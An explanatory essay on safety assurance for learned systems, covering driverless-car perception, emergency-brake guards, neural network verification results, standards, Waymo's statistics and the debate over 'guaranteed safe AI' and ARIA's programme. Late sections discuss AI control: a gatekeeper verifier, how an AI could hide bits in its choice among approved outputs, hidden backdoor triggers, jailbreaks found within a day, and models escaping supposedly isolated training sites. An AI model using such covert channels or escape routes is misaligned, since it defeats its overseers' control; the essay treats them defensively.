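| 2.6 | Bicycle |
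| 1.5 | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Bicycle |

The car kept changing its label for her, so it never predicted where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's method of combining sensor data particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure those methods either.

The accident also shows why multiplying error rates can be misleading. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1% of images and the camera takes ten images a second. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone for a whole second would be one in 10²⁰. But a dark coat that hides someone in one image will probably hide them in the next, so the actual chance could be close to 1%.

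### Guarding the network or examining it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to systems with learned components. From the dependability perspective, engineers trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler components that they can assure by ordinary methods. Engineers have long treated commercial software of uncertain origin similarly. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers look for evidence about the learned parts themselves by training them carefully, testing and analysing them, and restricting what they do.

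Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call these aims "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They observe that developers tend towards "safe AI" as AI makes up more of a system, and argue that they should do the opposite. Aircraft makers test a design they already understand almost completely, but assurance for a trained network has to rest almost entirely on tests.

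Tests can still support a modest claim. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands. But the tests must be a random sample of real use, and someone has to know the right answer to each one. Training datasets are so large that another AI system often labels them, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not regard such data as high quality.

Some systems can be shown to be safe with almost no trust in the network. Suppose a learned controller flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. This is the simplex arrangement again, and the safety argument holds whatever the network does. Designers can also choose the task so that this kind of conventional safeguard is possible.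 For example, a shuttle bus with its own isolated track does not need sophisticated perception to deal with traffic and pedestrians.

On an ordinary street, the guard must locate pedestrians, and the best methods for doing so use machine learning. A guard could check the car's actions against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but if it uses the same local model as the rest of the car, it will not brake for a pedestrian the perception system missed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that such systems need both perspectives. How much of the safety argument should rest on the network is still an open question.

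### An emergency brake as the guard

Automatic emergency braking is one guard that avoids machine learning. US regulators will require it on new cars and light trucks by September 2029. In its simple form, a radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a controller brakes when a collision is close. The controller does not need to identify the obstruction. Bloomfield and Rushby think that engineers can provide strong assurance for such a brake within a narrow operating domain, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour.

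The domain has to be narrow, as a calculation with illustrative figures shows. Suppose the radar reliably detects obstructions at 90 metres, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, and the car then slows at 8 m/s². From 80 miles per hour, the car needs 87 metres to stop, which is just within the radar's range. From 90 miles per hour it needs 109 metres, so it hits a stationary obstruction at about 39 miles per hour. On a wet road that allows only 5 m/s², it needs 135 metres even from 80 miles per hour, so the domain has to specify grip as well as speed.

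The brake can also act when it should not. The main driving system may already be planning to steer round the obstruction, or the radar may respond to something outside the brake's intended domain. Even when the car needs to slow down, slowing gently a few seconds earlier might have been enough. Braking hard on a highway may also cause an accident, because the car may be hit from behind. To avoid triggering the brake, the main system may have to replace a manoeuvre it has correctly assessed as safe with a worse one.

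Emergency braking also does not prevent most kinds of accident. One study sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. The American Automobile Association tested current emergency brakes, which are built to a lower, voluntary standard, and found that they helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. If forward collisions caused 40% of all harm, a brake that prevented every one of them would still leave the other 60%.

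Bloomfield and Rushby mention a more hopeful view, that a small set of guards might be enough because a car can do little in the last second before an accident except brake or swerve, however the accident began. Someone would still have to show that the guards choose correctly between the two, which depends on what is beside and behind the car.

### Layers between the network and the brake

Bloomfield and Rushby propose a safety system between the main system and the emergency brake to make harsh braking rare. In their example, the main system detects an object on the road, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. When the car gets close, the emergency brake detects an unclassified obstruction and stops the car abruptly. A safety system would have detected a possible hazard earlier and changed lanes as a precaution.

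The safety system also uses machine learning, so engineers cannot give it strong assurance. But they claim less for it, because it only has to reduce how often the brake acts. Suppose the main system drives towards a real obstruction once in 100 hours. If the safety system deals with 99% of these cases, the brake acts once in 10,000 hours. If it deals with only 90%, the brake acts once in 1,000 hours. The passengers then have a rougher ride and a higher risk of being hit from behind, but the car still stops. Nuclear power stations use three similar layers. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a strongly assured shutdown system stops it if the other two fail.

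Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of the layers, because the layers may not fail independently, just as the same snow can cover both the camera and the radar. Bloomfield and Rushby say that testing cannot feasibly show that failures are independent, and that there is no strong reason to expect them to be, because some situations are hard for any design. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any developer's test set would have included such a case.

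Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using several emergency guards, each for its own narrow domain, with a selector that recognises the current domain. A guard for city traffic might use radar and brake hard, while one for highways might use a camera to look further ahead and slow the car gently. These domains are the small regions that Koopman and colleagues proposed for proofs, and the safety argument again depends on identifying the current one correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the domain is simple enough for adequate assurance, perhaps without machine learning, but they do not demonstrate this.

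For the longer term, they favour perception that starts from the local model. The car would predict what its sensors should detect next and investigate any mismatch. If a vehicle it had been following suddenly vanished from view, the car would look for an explanation instead of simply deleting the vehicle from the model. It might infer that something unseen was in the way, such as a white lorry against bright clouds, and slow down. They expect this approach to justify only modest confidence, so the emergency brake would remain.

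### What tools can prove about a network

People who favour the trustworthiness perspective can offer proofs as well as tests. A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set or to find an input for which it does not.

Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

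y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the bounds gives only y ≤ 2. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. If x is positive, the second term is zero, and if x is negative, the first term is zero. In both cases y ≤ 1, which proves the claim. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a useful verifier has to settle most of them in large groups.

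*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of neural networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replace a large table of scores. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. It scores five possible instructions about turning. One property required that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

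Verifiers have improved considerably since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 verifiers and 30 sets of problems. Three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in less than two minutes per question. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the networks violate about a quarter of the properties checked. Each proved property concerns only a single piece of advice. Engineers would also need models of the aircraft's motion and the other pilot to conclude that two aircraft never collide, as in the proof about the ACAS X table.

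The table gives the best result by any one verifier in six of the sets:

| Problem set | Largest network (parameters) | Questions | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Indoor objects, camera moved slightly | 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Photographs, some or all pixels changed | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Images of a vehicle ahead, made by a network | 68 million | 21 | 8 | 12 |
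| Images, networks trained to be robust | Not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 |
| Traffic signs, all pixels changed | 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The best verifier proved every property of the 138-million-parameter network, though some of these allowed only one pixel to change. No verifier proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which are almost 80 times smaller. The competition also included an object detector, the kind of network that finds cars and people in a picture. The best verifier proved 66 of its 72 properties, but the detector was a much reduced version of a well-known design and took images only 52 pixels wide.

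The verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One early prototype did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in its output. The second-placed verifier had no recorded wrong answers, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. The organisers can expose a false claim of proof only if someone finds a counterexample. One verifier reported proofs for all 200 questions in a set about image networks, while the next best proved 123. The designers of that set had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so they warn that the set may not reveal false proofs. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle/HOL does for seL4.

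The network in the proof also differs slightly from the one in the car. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, and different computers may round differently. If an output in the proof is just within the limit, rounding may push the real network's output past it.

### Robust perception can still be wrong

Most of the image properties concern robustness. A verifier starts with a labelled image and proves that the network gives the same answer for every image close to it. An image usually counts as close if no pixel's colour values differ from the original by more than a limit ε. If ε is 1/255, each colour value may move up or down by at most one of the 255 steps between dark and bright.

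Developers have good reason to care about robustness, because changes too small for people to notice can make a network misread a picture completely, and small stickers can make it misread a real traffic sign. But Bloomfield and Rushby object that a safety argument needs accurate perception rather than robustness. For example, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust but never detects a pedestrian.

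The competition's figures show the difference. One network sorts small photographs into ten classes and classifies 85% of the test images correctly. For 60% of them, a verifier can prove that the answer stays correct when each colour value changes by up to two steps. The network misclassifies the remaining 15%, and a proof of robustness for those images would show only that it keeps giving the same wrong answer under such changes.

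The proofs also cover only very small changes to each image. In the problem set about a moving camera, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 30 m/s travels three million times that distance in a second, which changes nearly everything in the picture. A network trained on German traffic signs correctly classified about 96% of German test images, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the test used only types of sign that Germany also has. Proofs about small changes to German images would not have predicted that drop.

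Some researchers try to get closer to accurate perception by putting a second network in front of the first. The second network generates a picture from the true distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that represent the rest of the scene. A verifier can then check whether the first network's estimate of the distance agrees with the true distance. In 2026, the best verifiers proved this for 8 of 21 cases and refuted it for 12. Each proof covers only pictures that the second network can generate, and four numbers cannot describe every street. The second network has also become part of E, so someone has to compare its pictures with those from real cameras.

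Verification is much more useful for a learned controller that receives a few measured quantities instead of an image, because engineers can say exactly what the controller should do and the proof can cover every state within stated limits. One set of problems in the competition tested this kind of verification on control tasks with two to six quantities. Several verifiers settled all 12 questions, half of them with counterexamples. The methods used for conventional software largely apply to such controllers, but engineers still have to rely on guards and statistics for perception.

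### What the standards require

Road and aviation standards combine the two perspectives. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with harm from a vehicle in which nothing has broken, such as one whose camera is dazzled by a low sun. Developers use mainly simulation and test driving to look for conditions that make such a vehicle dangerous, including conditions nobody has thought of yet. They then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby report that critics want formal methods as well, because even a huge number of trials misses some cases.

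ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers following it derive requirements for the learned component from those for the whole vehicle, and show that the training and test data represent the conditions of use. They also write an assurance argument and keep monitoring the component after release. The document is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which is provisional and which ISO reviews after three years.

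UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for an autonomous product. It also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to detect when a claim in the case may be failing. For example, if the case claims that a car stays at least a metre from pedestrians, the developer counts how often it comes closer. If one car has many violations, it may have a dirty sensor, but violations across many cars suggest an error in the design or the safety case.

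In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its guidance on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The guidance centers on "learning assurance", in which developers justify the data, the training process and the claim that the network will perform as well on new inputs as on the test set. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation, which ran into 2026, on a first formal proposal for AI in aviation. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also studied formal methods for a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last. Several verifiers in the 2026 competition settled all 62 questions about networks of this kind. Guidance for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses conventional guards around complex functions.

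The road standards specify what developers must argue, but leave the developer and whoever reviews the case to decide how much evidence is enough. They set no limit on how many pedestrians a network may miss, and they do not require a proof that it will detect them.

### Statistics in Waymo's safety case

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published an account of its safety case in 2023. The main claim is that the taxis pose no unreasonable risk, which is weaker than a claim that no harm occurs. The case divides hazards into those from the vehicle and its equipment, those from the way it drives, and those that arise while the service is running.

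Waymo can support the conformance premise for brakes, wiring and computers with the usual inspections, fault analyses and tests. For the learned driving software, it relies on simulation, test tracks and road data, and compares the software's responses with those of a model of an attentive human driver. Evidence about the environment comes largely from the traffic that its cars have encountered. No proof derives the absence of collisions from a complete design model and environment model. Waymo relies largely on crash statistics instead of the entailment used in the argument for the heater.

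Those statistics are strong for common injuries. In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the choice of human benchmark affects the result, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The same 56.7 million miles are too few to show that Waymo matches human drivers on fatal accidents. Human drivers have a little over 10 per billion miles, so about 0.6 would be expected over that distance. Even if Waymo had none, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 53 per billion miles, about five times the human rate. It would need about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to support a claim of matching human drivers, and 3 billion to support a claim of being ten times safer. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so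 the safety case has to explain why miles driven by an earlier version count as evidence for the current one.

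## Proposals to give general-purpose AI the same kind of guarantee

Waymo can compare its taxis with human drivers because people have driven on the same streets for decades. A general-purpose AI system might write software and plan a factory's deliveries, and most of its possible tasks have no comparable record of human performance. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues (2024) propose going back to proofs about models, arguing that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. An AI model may also contain a hidden trigger that testers have no practical way of finding.

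### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A "guaranteed safe" AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, has three components besides the AI itself:

- A world model describes mathematically what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output. This is the environment model, E.
- A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. This is the safety requirement, R.
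- A verifier checks the AI's output against the other two and produces a certificate that outsiders can check. Its job is to establish the entailment premise.

The AI's output takes the place of the design model, D. Suppose someone asks a large AI model to design the thermostat for the baby's bedroom, and it proposes cutting the power at 27 °C. The verifier finds that the room could exceed 28 °C and rejects the design. The AI then proposes 25 °C, which the verifier accepts.

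The definition also includes a version of the environment premise, because it requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the possibilities. For conformance, Dalrymple and colleagues cite a plan by two members of the group, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Under this plan, engineers would start with sensors, memory and processors that have physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, and combine them into larger systems that have their own proofs.

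The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper limit on the probability of violating it, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

### What the proof is about

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that nobody can usefully reason about a large model's weights. Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can handle. He also rejects the shortcut of treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and supports formal verification as one method among several.

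Nora Ammann, another of the 17 researchers, largely agrees about the weights but replies that the guarantee does not concern the large model. In the thermostat example, the proof is about one cut-off temperature, however it was produced. If the task needs a learned controller, the verifier checks that controller, which can be much smaller than the AI that helped create it.

Dalrymple (2024) calls this arrangement a gatekeeper in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme. Large AI models would help people write the world model and specification, would search for proofs, and would train a controller simple enough to verify. The gatekeeper is a guard in the sense used for cars and aircraft, although it may have far more to check than an emergency brake does.

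An approved output could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, an AI that chooses among them can encode 10 bits in its choice. Ammann suggests also proving that no other output meets the specification. The AI can then only give the output or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have exactly one acceptable answer, so she also allows a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

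### Levels of rigour and limited horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. The numbers in the table are the levels in their ranking.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
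| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want in any context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. At level 8, a search also reports how much of the range of possible cases it covered. At level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

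These limits are relative to the world model, so a high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 world model, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, may be flawless but not hold in the real world because the model is wrong. Developers can also mix levels within a world model. They might describe a sensor rigorously but assume only that people's behavior stays within a stated range, because nobody can predict people exactly.

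Most guarantees would also apply only for a limited time. Suppose the world model has at most a probability ε of going wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. A plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is then safe in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a step lasts an hour and ε is one in 10,000, the probability is at least 99.8% for a day but only about 42% for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a short period. The system shuts down or switches to a safe mode if the verifier has not approved it again by the end of that period. They also want a runtime monitor and a trustworthy backup.

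Short periods make each proof easier, but someone still has to find evidence for the value of ε. An error that goes unnoticed in one period will probably still be there when the verifier approves the system for the next. Short periods also help only if the backup can undo whatever the system has started.

### Proofs about symbols and the physical world

Dickson objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms people fear from AI happen in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only to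 about 40%.

He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the simulation's starting state. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much.

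Jobst Heitzig raised a similar doubt in response to Omohundro (2024), *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, which invited questions about such proofs. He wrote that all models are wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what a guarantee about a model actually guarantees.

Omohundro answers that every branch of engineering already works this way. Mechanical engineers use equations for gears and bearings, based partly on physics and partly on experiments, to limit the probability that a machine fails. How accurate the model must be depends on the opponent. A rough model may be enough against ordinary human attackers, but a powerful AI would search for whatever the model leaves out.

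Ammann answers with the usual argument for a sound overapproximation, that a model can be right without being exact. The same applies to missing data about the starting state, since the heater's proof assumed only that the room started below 25 °C. This is a good answer wherever people know of a bound, but nobody has proposed a useful bound on what a person might do after a long conversation with a persuasive AI.

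Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson accepts that engineers can estimate failure rates, but he considers an estimated 1% chance that a machine makes a dangerous virus much less interesting than a promise that it never will. Ammann says the proposal does not promise 100% safety. If advocates mean a bound that depends on stated assumptions, they are making the same kind of claim as aircraft makers, and the disagreement is then about which domains allow such bounds.

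### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the original problem. In his words, "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem.

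Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can then dispute a particular assumption, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, instead of trusting the developer's general judgement. This is an advantage, but writing down an assumption adds no evidence for it. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right about which part takes the most work. People would also use threat modelling to find out what the world model has to contain, so the two can hardly replace each other.

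Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply. They reason that if a dangerous AI can reliably carry out complicated plans against people, the world must be predictable enough for sufficiently accurate models of it to be possible. But the AI needs only one plan that works, while the defenders' model has to cover every plan it might try.

Bloomfield and Rushby, writing as safety engineers, treat the proposal as an exception among AI safety plans. Most such plans rely on weak methods such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. They still find that the proposal covers only three of their eight engineering steps: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying that the system meets them. It leaves hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case at best implicit.

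Ammann proposes using AI to find weaknesses in specifications. An AI assistant could suggest missing parts of a model, point out contradictions, or describe a surprising situation that the specification allows. Human experts would then decide what to change. This should work well for mistakes within the model. For example, an assistant could show that the bedroom specification allows a room at 5 °C. But to find the curtain over the sensor, it would have to think of curtains, which requires hazard analysis and knowledge of real bedrooms. AI assistants may know a great deal about bedrooms, but the developer would need evidence that they mention the hazards that matter.

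Ammann accepts much of this in *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's revised plan of May 2026. She writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit those carefully. The plan includes research on helping people to express their goals, find hidden assumptions and agree on acceptable risks. It covers much of what Bloomfield and Rushby found missing, but the research is still to be done.

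### An electricity grid

Ammann considers the method suitable for domains, such as electricity grids, that scientists understand well and that chaotic processes do not dominate. Millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries will join Britain's grid over the next decade. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes SAGEflex, a project on coordinating these devices with many learned controllers that make local decisions but work together. According to the project's page, *ARIA SAGEflex*, such controllers lack safety guarantees, so grid operators have not adopted them.

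R could be the requirement that the grid's frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. D consists of the learned controllers and a guard that limits how much demand the controllers may switch on or off at once. E covers the physics of the grid, the largest failure that may occur, the speed of the reserves and the behaviour of everything outside the scheme.

If demand suddenly exceeds supply by P gigawatts, the frequency falls at a rate of about:

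50 × P / (2 × K) hertz per second

K is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machinery, in gigajoules. Suppose K is 100 and the reserves close the gap after one second (all the figures are illustrative). The frequency then falls by 0.25 hertz for each missing gigawatt, so a grid that starts at 50 hertz can survive a gap of 2 gigawatts. If E includes the possibility that a 1.2-gigawatt power station fails at the same moment, the guard must limit the controllers to 0.8 gigawatts, or about 114,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each. The proof does not depend on how the learned controllers decide.

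The environment premise is the weakest. Suppose E describes the physics correctly but omits an app that 200,000 car owners outside the scheme have installed, which starts charging their cars when a cheap tariff begins at midnight. The cars add 1.4 gigawatts of demand in one second. If the controllers are using their full allowance and the power station fails at that moment, the gap between supply and demand is 3.4 gigawatts and the frequency falls by 0.85 hertz.

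The operator can deal with this weakness by starting with a few thousand chargers and measuring frequency and demand continuously, so that it notices a midnight jump of 0.1 gigawatts long before it grows to 1.4. Attackers are harder to allow for, because someone who breaks into a charger company's server could switch all its chargers at once without warning.

Proving that the learned controllers keep the grid stable without a guard would be much harder. Ammann doubts that a direct proof is practical for a neural network controlling a power grid, and suggests training a second network to act as a certificate. The standard example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state of the system a number. The number is lowest in the desired state and falls over time whenever the system is in any other state, roughly like the height of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl. Finding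 such a function may take an enormous search, but a small, trusted program can check it with much less computation.

### DNA synthesis screening

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA from a sequence its user types in. Dalrymple and colleagues want machines that provably refuse dangerous orders, but they describe two very different versions. In one, the machine cannot make certain pathogens. In the other, an AI system checks that the risk of harmful uses of any sequence stays below a conservative limit.

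D is the same in both versions. The machine compares every order with a rule and makes only what passes. For the first version, the rule can be a list of known pathogens. Proving that the machine never makes a listed sequence then requires only comparing text, not biology. R is easy to prove because it covers only the listed pathogens and leaves out every new one, just as the heater's requirement left out the cold bedroom.

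For the second version, E has to describe how sequences cause disease. Hatfield-Dodds says that a similar proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that only a simulation of the whole body over several years could precisely predict a new virus's effects, and that a sequence might also do harm in other ways, such as by inserting itself into a person's DNA.

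Ammann replies that screening does not need a precise prediction. To infect someone, a virus has to use its proteins to get into a cell. The verifier could model how each of those proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If none of these interactions can let the virus in, the virus is not infectious. Screening this way would also block some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too, but wrongly blocking them is a safe error.

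This replaces 36 trillion cells with a list of pairs. If, for illustration, a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have 5,000 kinds of surface protein, there are 50,000 pairs to check. The weakest premise is again the one about the environment, because each check relies on a prediction about chemistry. If the model misses a real interaction once in a million pairs, the chance of missing at least one among 50,000 could be as high as 5%. Someone trying to get past the screen could also keep trying designs until they found one with an interaction the model misses.

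Ammann says this kind of screening is beyond current capabilities. The screening model would also be harder to correct than the grid's model. A grid operator can learn from small departures every night, whereas the first clear sign of an error in the screening model might be an outbreak. The conformance premise is also weaker than usual, because the owner may have a reason to tamper with the machine, and the proof alone cannot show that the machine in the room matches the verified design.

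### Why both sides leave out conversation

Neither the critics nor the defenders expect a proof that a chatbot is safe. To explain why, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Cutting down on salt, for example, is good for many people but dangerous for a few. The world model would therefore have to include much of human life. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way of reading beliefs from a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

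A simpler measure, such as a list of forbidden words, may match people's judgement in ordinary conversations, but it is likely to stop matching when a capable system searches for answers that satisfy the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dickson adds that false information may cause harm far from the chat. The person who receives an answer may post it anywhere, so the modeller cannot tell whose minds to include in the model. A genuine photograph with a misleading caption can also deceive people.

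Ammann says natural language is too open a domain for safety to be formally specified. She proposes that a very capable AI not talk to people directly, which would protect them from manipulation, and that its work reach the world only through the verifier. Critics ask what share of valuable work the AI could still do. They also complain that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility but to general-purpose AI when they discuss importance.

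Dalrymple's original plan partly answers the first question. He reasoned that countries might agree to use very powerful AI only behind gatekeepers if this delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and made the rest safe to use within 15 years. Both figures come from a simplified model of how countries compete. Ammann adds that the same method could produce many narrow applications, which together might cover a large part of the economy. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also expects people to turn verified tools into agents by adding a simple loop that queries the tool for the best action and carries it out.

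### What ARIA has built and changed

ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has run the main public attempt to build such systems since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to build modelling and proof tools, pay one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning, and demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing or clinical trials. By April 2025, ARIA had chosen nine teams to prepare applications, including SAGEflex.

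In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and redirected the £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had meant to fund would probably soon arrive anyway.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications. The programme had meant to offer the gatekeeper as a safer way to use powerful AI than open access through a chat interface. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes Dalrymple, now an adviser, as saying in January 2026 that the science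 needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the damage.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, have already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power and water systems.

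A firewall avoids much of the difficulty with environment models. E can let an attacker send any message, so the proof does not depend on predicting what attackers will do. The weakest premise is then probably conformance, as it was for Spectre. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that reads the same memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip. The program is correct, but the memory chip's behaviour does not match its digital model. He proposes modelling the electrical effect and having AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous pattern.

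ARIA opened its first cybersecurity call in May 2026. The blog post *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the total at £20 million and describes eight-week sprints in which an independent team attacks the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team of builders and £2 million to £3 million for the attackers. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announced a rolling call from 4 September, with the first decisions due on 30 November. ARIA had not named the winners of the first call when it announced the rolling call.

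The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. It is now working with industrial partners on applications. No one seems to have published results from an AI system that runs a grid, a supply chain or any other physical process under this kind of guarantee. Critics have asked for such a demonstration since 2024, and the change of plan makes one less likely before the programme ends. The cybersecurity teams may produce evidence sooner, but it would cover software that AI helped to write and prove correct, not a general-purpose AI acting in the world.

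### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable new models. A safety case is an assurance case for safety, and it can rest on evidence other than proofs. The proposal is therefore broader than guaranteed safe AI and does not depend on a complete world model.

The timing makes all three premises harder to establish. Before training, there is no model to test for conformance, and nobody knows in detail what the finished model will be able to do. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that general-purpose models are components for many applications, so model developers cannot describe the environment or analyse its hazards in the usual way. Application developers have to do that later. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to them.

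A developer can say much more about the training site. R might be that nothing the model does during training affects any computer outside the site. D would describe the barriers, such as a network that blocks every connection except those on a short list. As with the firewall, E could allow the model to try any sequence of commands. Engineers could then prove that the barriers hold in the design, whatever the model is capable of.

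They would still have to show that the real network matches the design. During 2026, evaluations that developers had assumed were isolated turned out not to be. A case for a training run would therefore need evidence from the actual machines, such as attempts to get out by every route an independent team can think of. These attempts would be repeated after each change to the network. The case could also cover only a limited period. The developer might justify training up to a certain point, test the partly trained model at that point, and use the results to decide whether to continue.

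Such barriers control what the model can do to computers. The environment also includes the staff who read the model's answers and act on its suggestions, and a network rule does not limit what they might do.
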